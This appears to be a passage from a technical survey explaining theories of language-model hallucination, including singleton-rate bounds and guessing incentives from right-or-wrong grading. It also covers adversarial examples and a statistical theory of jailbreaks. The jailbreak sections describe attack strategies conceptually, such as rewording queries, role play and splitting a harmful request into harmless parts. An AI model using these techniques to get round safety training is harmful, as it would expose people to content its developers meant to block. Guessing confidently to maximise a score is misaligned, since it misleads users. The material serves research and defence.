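The argument has a gap, because L is an average over the whole distribution, whereas training uses a sample. A model that only repeats its training texts fits the sample very well, but its δ equals the total probability of the valid texts missing from the sample, as long as there are more possible errors than training texts. The theorem therefore applies to models that have learned in pretraining to spread probability beyond their training texts, and tests are needed to establish how well calibrated real models are.

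### Facts without a pattern

The theorem changes little when prompts are added. Each prompt c has its own valid responses V_c and errors E_c, and the middle term becomes max|V_c|/min|E_c|. Kalai and colleagues then apply the theorem to arbitrary facts. In this model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from the possible answers and independently of all other questions, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. Each training response is either the right answer or an abstention.

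The answers to unseen questions have no influence on training, so we can imagine choosing them after training. The trained model's implied labels are then wrong, on average, on half of the quiz for each such question, whatever those labels are. Twice err_iiv is therefore about equal to the missing mass, which is the probability that a new example answers a question that the training data did not.

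Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a simple estimate for it, the share of examples seen exactly once. Suppose ten training examples mention one person three times, two people twice each, and three people once each. The estimated probability that the next example is about somebody new is then 3/10. The singleton rate sr applies this estimate to questions and leaves out abstentions. With probability at least 99%, any algorithm trained on N examples produces a model with

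err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The second term is there because each question has two valid responses, and the third allows for an unlucky sample. For birthdays with sr = 0.2, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, a million examples give

0.2 − 0.005 − 0.118 ≈ 0.08

With 100 million examples, the third term falls to 0.015 and the bound rises to 0.18. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The informal version of the result, that a 20% singleton rate implies a hallucination rate of at least 20%, leaves out these corrections.

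They also prove that the bound is nearly the best possible. One calibrated algorithm memorises every answer in the data, abstains at the rate found in the data, and otherwise guesses at random. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, its error rate is at most about 0.201. So under these assumptions, the lowest hallucination rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate. Most country capitals appear many times in a corpus, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

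Adding abstentions to the corpus does not solve the problem of hallucination, because those abstentions reflect what its writers did not know. A calibrated model learns to abstain on each question as often as the writers did, even if they could answer it and the model cannot.

These are generalisation errors without any distribution shift. The theorem also does not fit well with the claim that failure rates rise with distance from the training data. For arbitrary facts, a model can be right on every question whose answer is in the data but can only guess on the others, however similar their wording. The failure rate therefore jumps instead of rising gradually. Most real facts have some pattern, so a gradual rise may reappear. For instance, a person's first name gives some clue to the decade of their birth, but hardly any to the day.

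### Errors that more data would not remove

If no model in a family can separate valid responses from errors, the bound holds whatever the size of the corpus. Let opt be the lowest is-it-valid error rate that any model in the family can reach with any threshold. Then err ≥ 2·opt − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ. For multiple-choice questions with C options and no abstention, Kalai and colleagues prove the simpler bound err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt. In the earlier example of "her mind" and "his mind", C = 2 and opt = 1/2, so the error rate is at least one half.

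They also apply the theorem to problems that are too hard to compute. Suppose the prompts ask for the decryption of a coded message and the training data contain only correct decryptions. If the model can't break the code, it can't tell correct decryptions from wrong ones, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. With a million possible messages and δ = 0, it gives a wrong decryption more than 99.999% of the time. The model fails because it can't find the rule linking codes to messages, even though that rule is exact.

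*Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists distribution shift as a further factor, alongside hard computation and false statements in the training data. It suggests that shift may contribute to errors in counting letters, but attributes them more to a poor model, because DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably. The theorem does not cover shift, because it assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution. The paper says error rates are likely to be higher when that assumption fails, but does not derive how much higher.

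### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training does not have to preserve calibration, so developers could in principle train these errors away. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models makes this harder. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score only 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

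When answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model asked for someone's birthday has a higher expected score if it guesses a random date than if it abstains, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is still true when the model can use a search engine but the search finds nothing.

A penalty for errors does change it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability c of being right, its expected score is

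c − (1 − c)·t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when c is greater than t, so a model that maximises its score abstains when its confidence is below t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. Some national examinations have long used such penalties. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question itself, in the main benchmarks rather than in separate tests for hallucination.

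In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring affects which methods look worth adopting. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer would therefore reject the safeguard if they ranked methods by accuracy, but adopt it if they penalised errors.

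When the question stated the penalty, the safeguard helped at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the instructions told the model to make its best guess, and the second answer was used to choose between two candidates. Models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard still scored below zero, which is worse than always abstaining. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough for an overconfident model. Experiments that reward abstention during training test more directly whether incentives can change this.

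### Bad generalisation or the wrong target?

The explanation that training rewards guessing is an alternative to the claim that failures come from distance to the training data. It is still compatible with describing a model as a fitted mapping, because training fits models to rewards as well as examples. A model that perfectly matched an error-free pretraining distribution would never state a falsehood, so the errors of a real model trained on that distribution come from an imperfect fit. A model that perfectly maximised right-or-wrong scores would still guess at every question it could not answer, and its errors would result from maximising the score.

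Better generalisation would reduce errors of the first kind but could make the second kind more common, since a model that had learned to always give an answer would do so on new questions too. Developers therefore need to improve the model's knowledge or learning to reduce the first kind, and change the reward to reduce the second.

The two causes also combine. Suppose a model lacks the answer to 20% of questions and guesses on all of them. Ignoring lucky guesses, it is wrong 20% of the time. If a better reward gets it to abstain on three quarters of those questions, its error rate falls to 5%, although it has learned no new facts. The statistical theorem is about how many answers the model lacks, and the argument about grading is about how often it guesses when it lacks one.

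The evidence for the argument about grading is less direct. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is optimal under common benchmarks and that a useful safeguard scores poorly on them. They don't measure how much benchmark scores influenced the training of any particular model. In a summary for OpenAI, they accept that evaluations affect hallucinations only indirectly, through developers who choose data, training methods and models with the scores in mind. GPT-5-mini often abstains even though these benchmarks favour guessing, so developers can evidently resist the pressure.

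### Can a model escape by giving up calibration?

The table of birthday models shows that an uncalibrated model can avoid all errors, but the model that did so without having the answer refused every question. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) study uncalibrated models that also produce new statements. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which has no prompts. A source such as Wikipedia contains at most K statements, all of which count as facts, and the training data are a sample of them. Let U be the set of possible statements that are not in the training data. The model's innovation rate g(U) is the total probability it assigns to statements in U.

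The crucial assumption is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. At most K of them are facts, so each has probability at most K/|U|. A model that gives positive probability to any unseen statement therefore hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, whether or not it is calibrated. Das and Srivastava also bound the rate. For any η between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − η,

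hallucination rate ≥ g(U)·(1 − K/(η|U|))

With a million facts, a trillion unseen statements and η = 0.01, at least 99.99% of the probability that the model assigns to new statements goes to false ones. The size of the corpus affects the bound only through U.

They prove a second bound for cases where a failure probability of 1% is too high. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the hallucination rate is at least g(U)/(K + 1). At most K new statements can be facts, so a model that spreads its probability thinly over many new statements must put some of it on errors. If the model concentrates on one new statement instead, that statement is almost certainly false.

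The assumption behind both bounds leaves almost no room for generalisation. Under it, a model that has learned addition has no more reason to write "213 + 489 = 702" than "213 + 489 = 703". This is the No Free Lunch theorem's equal weighting, applied to unseen statements. Das and Srivastava allow a weaker assumption, in which some unseen statements are up to r times as likely as the average, but their bounds weaken as r grows. Their framework also counts a true statement as a hallucination if it never appears in the source.

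To test whether the link holds when the assumptions fail, Das and Srivastava trained simple models on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it. Human raters and four language models then judged whether the output could be a review. For every judge, the share of bad outputs closely followed the share of new outputs. This is weak evidence about modern models, because word-counting models trained on so little text have few ways to produce something both new and sensible. Judging whether a text could be a review is also different from judging whether it is true. They leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

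### Valid output against broad output

Das and Srivastava's model can avoid hallucination by repeating its training data. Another line of theory studies how much valid text a generator must leave out if it produces only new text and eventually stops making mistakes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced this setting in 2024 as "language generation in the limit". *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) describes it as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language K, an infinite set of strings, from a known countable list. The adversary then reveals the strings of K one at a time, and after each one the generator must output a string it has not yet seen. The generator wins if, from some step on, all its outputs belong to K.

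A generator can win without identifying K. Gold and Angluin showed that identifying K is usually impossible, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list of candidate languages, some generator wins. As *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains, their method keeps moving to more restrictive candidates, which ensures that its output is eventually valid but may confine it to a small part of K.

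Suppose, for example, that the strings are positive whole numbers. The first language contains the numbers with one non-zero digit, such as 7, 40 and 300. The second contains those with at most two non-zero digits, the third those with at most three, and so on. The list also includes the language of all positive whole numbers. After seeing 7, 40 and 300, a cautious generator might output 5,000, which belongs to every language on the list. If K is the language of all positive whole numbers, this output is valid, but a generator that keeps to such safe choices covers very little of K. Only 54 numbers below a million have a single non-zero digit, and 1,269 have at most two. No finite set of examples can establish that K contains every positive whole number, because any such set also fits one of the smaller languages.

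This is another form of the problem of the two curves. A model that avoids every risk keeps its output valid but leaves out much of what it could truthfully have produced. Researchers compare this to mode collapse, in which a real model produces only a small part of the range of possible outputs.

How much breadth the generator must give up depends on how breadth is measured. Kleinberg and Wei had earlier ordered the strings of K and measured breadth as the fraction of the first n that the generator ever outputs, as n grows. They proved that, for every countable list, a generator can reach a fraction of at least 1/2 in the limit while eventually outputting only valid strings. No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can reveal half of the strings before the generator outputs them. In the example, a generator can achieve breadth by returning to small numbers that it skipped when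 they seemed risky.

**Deadlines take away this option.** In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026), the i-th string of K counts only if the generator outputs it by step D(i). For some lists, including ones built like the digits example, every generator that eventually stops erring then has a guaranteed breadth of zero, whatever the deadlines. The adversary can spend a very long time revealing only numbers with one non-zero digit. To become valid for the first language, a generator must output mostly such numbers, so it misses the deadlines for nearly all the others. The adversary then does the same with numbers that have two non-zero digits, and so on.

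Allowing a few errors restores the breadth. Ganju and colleagues prove that a generator can reach 1/2 again with an error rate that shrinks towards zero, provided that the deadlines D(i) grow faster than linearly in i. They also show that with D(i) = i², the error rate must shrink more slowly than 1/√t, which is about one error per thousand outputs at step one million, ignoring constants. If the deadlines grow only linearly, no error rate that shrinks to zero is enough. In this setting, the generator has to hallucinate to cover that much of the language on time, but the rate of hallucination can be small.

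Kleinberg and Wei's 2026 paper changes the measure in another way, to detect large gaps anywhere in K, which an average can hide. For example, if we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k for every k, the remaining whole numbers have density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. For some countable lists, every generator that eventually becomes valid must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost empty. If similar texts lie close together, such a region might be a topic on which a generator writes almost nothing. When each string has two or more coordinates, large gaps can be unavoidable even if the list contains only one language. The generator then knows K from the start, so those gaps come from the geometry of the measure and not from a need for caution.

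Some collections of languages cannot be generated without endless errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let a generator make errors forever and limit only the share of steps on which it makes them. For every rate β above zero, they construct a collection that a generator can handle at error rate β but at no lower rate. They also construct one for which the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string. All these collections are uncountable, since a generator can eventually stop making errors on any countable one. Computer programs can recognise only countably many languages, so each of these collections includes languages that no program can recognise. This makes the hierarchy of error rates hard to apply to practical systems.

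*PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) replaces the adversary with random samples. It shows that if a generator meets a balance condition and has a low hallucination rate and near-complete breadth, it has approximately learned the target distribution. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' observation that a model that perfectly copied the training distribution would make no errors but would need too much data.

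None of these games has prompts, so a generator can always choose something safe to write. A chatbot has to respond to the user's question, and the closest it can come to a safe choice is to abstain. The results support the view that there is a trade-off between avoiding falsehoods and covering everything worth saying. They give no estimate of how often to expect a released model to hallucinate, because the lists and the adversary are chosen to be as difficult as possible.

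### Is hallucination inevitable?

The best-known argument for inevitability comes from computability theory. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a hallucination as any difference between a model's output and a computable right answer. Suppose one can list all the models as h₁, h₂, h₃, … and all the prompts as s₁, s₂, s₃, …. Define the right answer to each prompt sᵢ as some string that none of the first i models gives to that prompt. Then each model hᵢ is wrong on sᵢ and every later prompt, so the third model, for example, is wrong on every prompt from s₃ onwards.

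This proves that no listed model is right on every prompt for every possible set of right answers. But the set of right answers on which the models fail is artificial and depends on the models' outputs. The proof gives no reason to think that people's birthdays or dissertation titles depend on model outputs in this way. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the right answer is something else.

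Kalai and colleagues reply that a system can abstain, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated pretrained models. They agree that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer a model could find. In the OpenAI summary, they add that a model can need less ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge than to answer correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

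Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility proof but deny that it explains the failures of real models. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, they show that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes. An infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. For example, suppose only one prompt in a million is longer than a certain length. A model that has memorised the right answers to all shorter prompts could be wrong on every one of the infinitely many longer prompts and still err only once in a million prompts on average.

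A model that only memorises can need an enormous amount of data to have "enough data". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens. Most are nonsense, and a model that learns general rules needs far fewer examples, but rules do not help with arbitrary facts. For those, the singleton rate is a better guide to how far a real corpus is from being large enough. If a fifth of the examples in a corpus of 100 million state a birthday that appears nowhere else in it, a calibrated model still gets about a fifth of new birthday questions wrong, although a larger corpus could in principle bring the error rate close to zero.

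## Theory of adversarial inputs and jailbreaks

A low average error rate protects against jailbreaks much less than it protects against hallucinations. Users run into most hallucinations by accident, but people who write jailbreaks try many inputs and keep the ones that work, so they can find failures that are too rare to matter in ordinary use.

### Average error and worst-case error

Let E be the set of inputs that a function f gets wrong. Its average error is μ(E), the probability that an input from the training distribution lies in E. An attacker only needs E to contain some input within reach. If the attacker starts from an input x with correct output y and can add any change δ from a permitted set, the loss that matters is the average over x of

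max_δ L(f(x + δ), y)

This can be large even if μ(E) is tiny. Suppose a function is wrong on one input in a trillion. A tester who draws a million random inputs a day would take about 2,700 years, on average, to find an error. An attacker who makes small changes to an input, and can measure after each one whether the output has moved in the wanted direction, may need only a few hundred steps.

Researchers studied this gap in image classifiers years before ChatGPT. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that training a classifier involves calculating how to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and that an attacker can use the same method to calculate how to adjust each pixel to raise it. The changed picture looks the same to a person, but the network may assign it to another class with high confidence.

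### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) presents a task simple enough to show where the errors are. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The point's distance from the centre is enough to determine the answer.

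One of their networks rotates the input to get coordinates z, computes α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀², and answers "outer sphere" if the sum is greater than 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 values of α lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. Yet 325 of the 500 values were outside that range (a figure caption gives 394), and each of these makes the network misclassify some points on one of the spheres.

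Random tests miss these points because the errors from the wrong values usually cancel out. Suppose half the values are 0.4 and half are 1.2, so that all 500 are wrong. A typical point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length along each group of axes, which gives a sum of 0.8 and the right answer. A typical outer point gives 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35, which is also right. The network misclassifies an inner point only if more than three quarters of the point's squared length lies along the axes with value 1.2, which happens less than once in 10¹⁵ random draws. But an attacker can reach such a point from a typical one by moving about 0.26, while two random points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.4 apart.

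Gilmer and colleagues found the same thing in a more ordinary network, trained on 50 million points. It also made no errors in 20 million tests, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. The misclassified points are in-distribution, because training points are drawn uniformly from each sphere. Distance from the training data would therefore not identify them.

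They also proved that, for any network, points on the inner sphere are on average close to an error. If errors cover a share μ of the sphere in n dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For n = 500, this limit is 0.10 when the error rate is 1% and 0.21 when it is one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only about doubles it. The average distance is largest when the errors form a single cap around a pole. Even then it is small, because in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and a cap with just 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

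On this evidence, adversarial examples are a sign of poor fit. The network has almost learned the right rule, and an attacker exploits the remaining errors. When Gilmer and colleagues gave the squaring network an unlimited supply of fresh points instead of a fixed million, all 500 values came out right. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest number of points to produce a classifier for the spheres that is nearly perfect even under attack. So the data contained enough information, but standard training didn't extract it.

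Another of their experiments complicates this reading. When they started the squaring network at a perfect solution and kept training it, its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Training to lower the average loss rewards extra confidence on typical points, which can push a function away from a rule that is right everywhere.

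The theorem explains much less about real pictures. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. These errors were much closer than the geometry requires, so their closeness must have another cause.

### Features that do predict the label

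Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that the network has learned real patterns that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the images x is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image, but some useful features are not robust.

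For example, suppose an image contains 100 faint patterns, and each measures 0.2y, where y is the label (1 or −1), plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pattern gives the right class 58% of the time, but the average of all 100 gives it 98% of the time. Training a network for accuracy therefore favours using the patterns. But an attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.4 against the label, less than half the noise's standard deviation, makes the average wrong 98% of the time.

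To test whether real networks do this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a new class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network only on these altered photographs and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% by chance.

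In a second version, the new labels followed a fixed rule; for example, every dog was labelled a cat. A network that relied on visible content would have learned to match it to the wrong classes and failed the test, but the new network still got 43.7% right.

The alterations must therefore have contained information that predicts the class of ordinary photographs, because a second network could not have learned to classify such photographs from alterations that exploited only accidental flaws in the first. The result also helps explain why an attack on one network often works on others, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. Of five network designs, those that learned most from the altered photographs were also the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

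The network generalises well by the usual measure, because the faint patterns hold on new photographs, although its designers never meant it to use them. The visible shape and the faint patterns agree in the training photographs. As with the two curves through three points, the data therefore don't determine which of them a function should follow when an attacker makes them disagree.

The two readings are compatible because there are different kinds of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a second network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that traces of visible features may leak into the altered pictures, though this leakage explains only a little of the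 accuracy in the random version and would have lowered accuracy in the fixed-rule version.

Other researchers question how different the non-robust features are from those people use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small details that people also use to recognise things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test, under which features count as useful only if a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

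The two causes need different remedies. More data and better fitting should remove errors like those found on the spheres, but they would not stop a network from using faint patterns that really do predict the label. To prevent that, developers have to change what training rewards.

### A statistical framework for jailbreaks

Safety training has the same gap between average and worst case. It trains a model to refuse a sample of harmful requests, but a model that rarely fails on similar requests can still have failures that an attacker can find. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) develop this comparison into a theory in *Mission Impossible*.

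Su and colleagues split every prompt into a concept c, which is the information requested, and a query q, which is the wording around it. "A tutorial on making a cake" is a concept, and "tell me how to" is a query. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, while the query affects only their probabilities. This assumption is partly a convention, because they count any part of a query that changes the possible responses as part of the concept.

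Their first theorem is about pretraining. It measures a model's error on a prompt by the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of responses. If a share α of the prompts in the training distribution have harmful concepts, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average error on those prompts is at most

(1/α)·(R̂ + √[(KL + log 1/δ) / 2n])

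Here R̂ is the average error on the n training prompts, and KL measures how far training has moved the distribution over possible models from its starting point. Suppose the second bracket equals 0.01 and a tenth of the prompts are harmful. The average error on harmful prompts is then at most 0.1. If the true distribution gives harmful responses 90% of the probability, the model therefore gives them at least 80% on average. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the bound is 10, which is useless because the error never exceeds 1. When the bound is useful, harmful output from a pretrained model results from good generalisation, because the model reproduces what its corpus contains.

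Safety training then has to suppress these responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence between the new model p and the earlier model p₀. The penalty prevents the model from drifting into useless behaviour, such as refusing everything. The best solution gives a response e to a prompt x the probability

p(e|x) ∝ p₀(e|x)·exp(r(x, e)/β)

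where r is the reward. The exponential is never zero, so every response that was possible before training remains possible. For example, suppose the earlier model is equally likely to give a harmful response and a refusal, the refusal earns 1 more unit of reward, and β = 0.1. The odds of the harmful response fall by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 1 in 22,000.

Language models normally give every possible text a probability above zero, so showing that harmful responses keep some probability is a weak finding by itself. How far an attacker can raise that probability is more important. Su and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful if the total probability of harmful responses reaches a threshold p. The threshold should be small, because an attacker can ask repeatedly and will need about 1/p attempts to get a harmful response.

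Their second theorem represents a model's behaviour on a prompt as a list of n probabilities, one for each possible response. It assumes that by changing the query, the attacker can move this list a distance ε towards the harmful region. The attacker then succeeds with probability at least

1 − γ_s·(1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where a grows with the number of harmful responses, roughly as (|E_h| − 1 − (n − 1)p)/√((n − 1)p(1 − p)), and E_h is the set of those responses. The factor γ_s measures how strongly safety training concentrates models in the region that the attacker can't reach harm from. Take n = 1,001 possible responses, 11 of them harmful, with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. Then a is about 0, and the bound is 94% for γ_s = 1 and 43% for γ_s = 10. For γ_s = 18 it is negative and guarantees nothing.

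Su and colleagues call jailbreaks unavoidable under their assumptions. They point out that a corpus contains far more ways to phrase a harmful answer than developers could match with handwritten refusals. But a model can put almost all its probability on a single refusal, however many harmful phrasings exist. The theorem allows for this through γ_s, but nobody has measured γ_s in a released model. The theorem also assumes that rewording moves the output towards harm, which is much of what a theory of jailbreaks should explain. A real model might treat all rewordings of a request nearly alike, which would make ε small.

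Under the framework, a jailbreak requires two conditions. First, the model must still respond sensibly to prompts unlike its training prompts, which is the ability side of mismatched generalisation. Second, the penalty must keep the model close to an earlier model that complied, which resembles competing objectives. Su and colleagues changed the penalty so that, for harmful prompts, it compares the new model's response with the earlier model's response to a safer version of the prompt. The average success rate of attacks on one benchmark fell only from 42.0% to 37.0%.

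### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can the brightness of a pixel, and gradients give only rough guidance about which token to replace. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated attacks on image classifiers outperform people, whereas people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated searches do. These searches typically produce gibberish, which is the closest textual equivalent of a perturbed image.

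Many other jailbreaks use role play, persuasion or a long conversation, and a person reading them can see what they ask for. An altered photograph of a dog is puzzling because a person notices no change, whereas in these jailbreaks the change is obvious and the request is still plainly harmful, yet the model complies. Ilyas and colleagues' account could still apply if models rely on wording that usually goes with harmful requests to decide when to refuse, but their experiment gives no direct evidence of this. A model might also recognise that the request is harmful and comply because another trained aim outweighs refusal.

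Attackers also face different limits on images and text. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, each pixel may change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which is meant to keep the correct label the same. Text attacks have no comparable limit, because developers want a model to avoid harmful output whatever the input. "Harmful" also has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that judge can be wrong or vulnerable to attack. Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with exact definitions. One example is the rule against writing "purple" described earlier, which existing defences still failed to enforce.

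Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to solve than adversarial images, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in all contexts, while an image classifier has to be right about every picture. Rando and colleagues reply that these outputs can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into individually harmless questions.

### Can training remove adversarial errors?

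In a 2018 online discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, disagreed about whether greater scale could eliminate adversarial inputs. Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent, the usual training method, to contain "weird squiggles", where inputs that look typical break the intended labelling. He thought that no realistic increase in computing power would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every small variation of an image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to work.

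At each step, adversarial training searches for the permitted change to a training example that most increases the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed example. This targets the worst-case loss directly, so it penalises both leftover errors and useful features that an attacker can reverse.

Adversarial training has steadily improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but this has taken a lot of computation. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra computation helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.7% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted curves to hundreds of training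 runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

People's estimated accuracy on the attacked images was also about 90%, which weakens the support that the predicted 90% ceiling gives Yudkowsky. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong, and the estimate assumes that people would have got all the others right. People fell short of 100% because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the old label no longer fitted. The estimate is rough because the three people were members of the research team. Leaving out the 727 images judged invalid raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and the people's to 96.5%.

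*Ironing Out the Squiggles* sides cautiously with Christiano, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv and colleagues. They trained image networks adversarially and then attacked them with larger changes than those used in training. The changes that fooled the networks also altered what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The networks' remaining weaknesses therefore overlapped with those of human vision. A commenter on the post objected that adversarial training treats symptoms, because it requires specifying the permitted attacks in advance. For small changes to images, the evidence supports Christiano's view that robustness is possible, though it also supports Yudkowsky's concern about the resources required.

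In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested language models with up to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Increasing size alone did not reliably make models harder to attack. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. Adversarial training helped much more. In several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

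This protection came from training against hostile text at the end of the input. When the researchers moved the text slightly forward, the larger models kept most of their protection, but when they put it at the start, no model was reliably protected. Adversarial training also fits a model to examples, and here it generalised better to attacks near those examples than to distant ones, as the distance claim predicts.

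Howe and colleagues also found that when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs, at every model size studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continued. The study tested classifiers on tasks with clear right answers, against attacks that inserted short strings, which makes the defender's task easier than protecting a chatbot against every possible conversation.

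Rando and colleagues accept that newer chatbots are generally harder to jailbreak, but regard this as progress in the average case. They see barely any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. In 2018, Christiano hoped for models that never fail catastrophically. He argued that this did not require perfect classification, because models could keep a wide margin around dangerous behaviour instead of tracing its exact boundary. A chatbot with a wide margin would refuse some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The margin would not stop an attacker who splits a harmful request into parts that each fall well outside it.

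## Fine-tuning experiments on hallucination

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers can change one feature of those examples and observe how the model's answers to new questions change. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* to study how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs. Its responses resembled those paired with other unfamiliar inputs in the fine-tuning data, whether those were specific answers or "I don't know".

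### The best blind guess

A pretrained model already links a familiar question to its answer, so fine-tuning only has to bring the answer out. An unfamiliar question has no such link, and the model learns its answer slowly, if at all. It can still lower its training loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with unfamiliar questions. The best response distribution for this purpose is

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

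where the sum covers the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, sᵢ is the label or reward function for example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess", because it is the same whatever the question. With the usual loss, −log P(label), it is simply the mix of labels on the unfamiliar examples. If 30% of them have the label B, the blind guess is B 30% of the time. The hypothesis is that a model learns P_unf during fine-tuning and falls back on it when it later receives an unfamiliar question.

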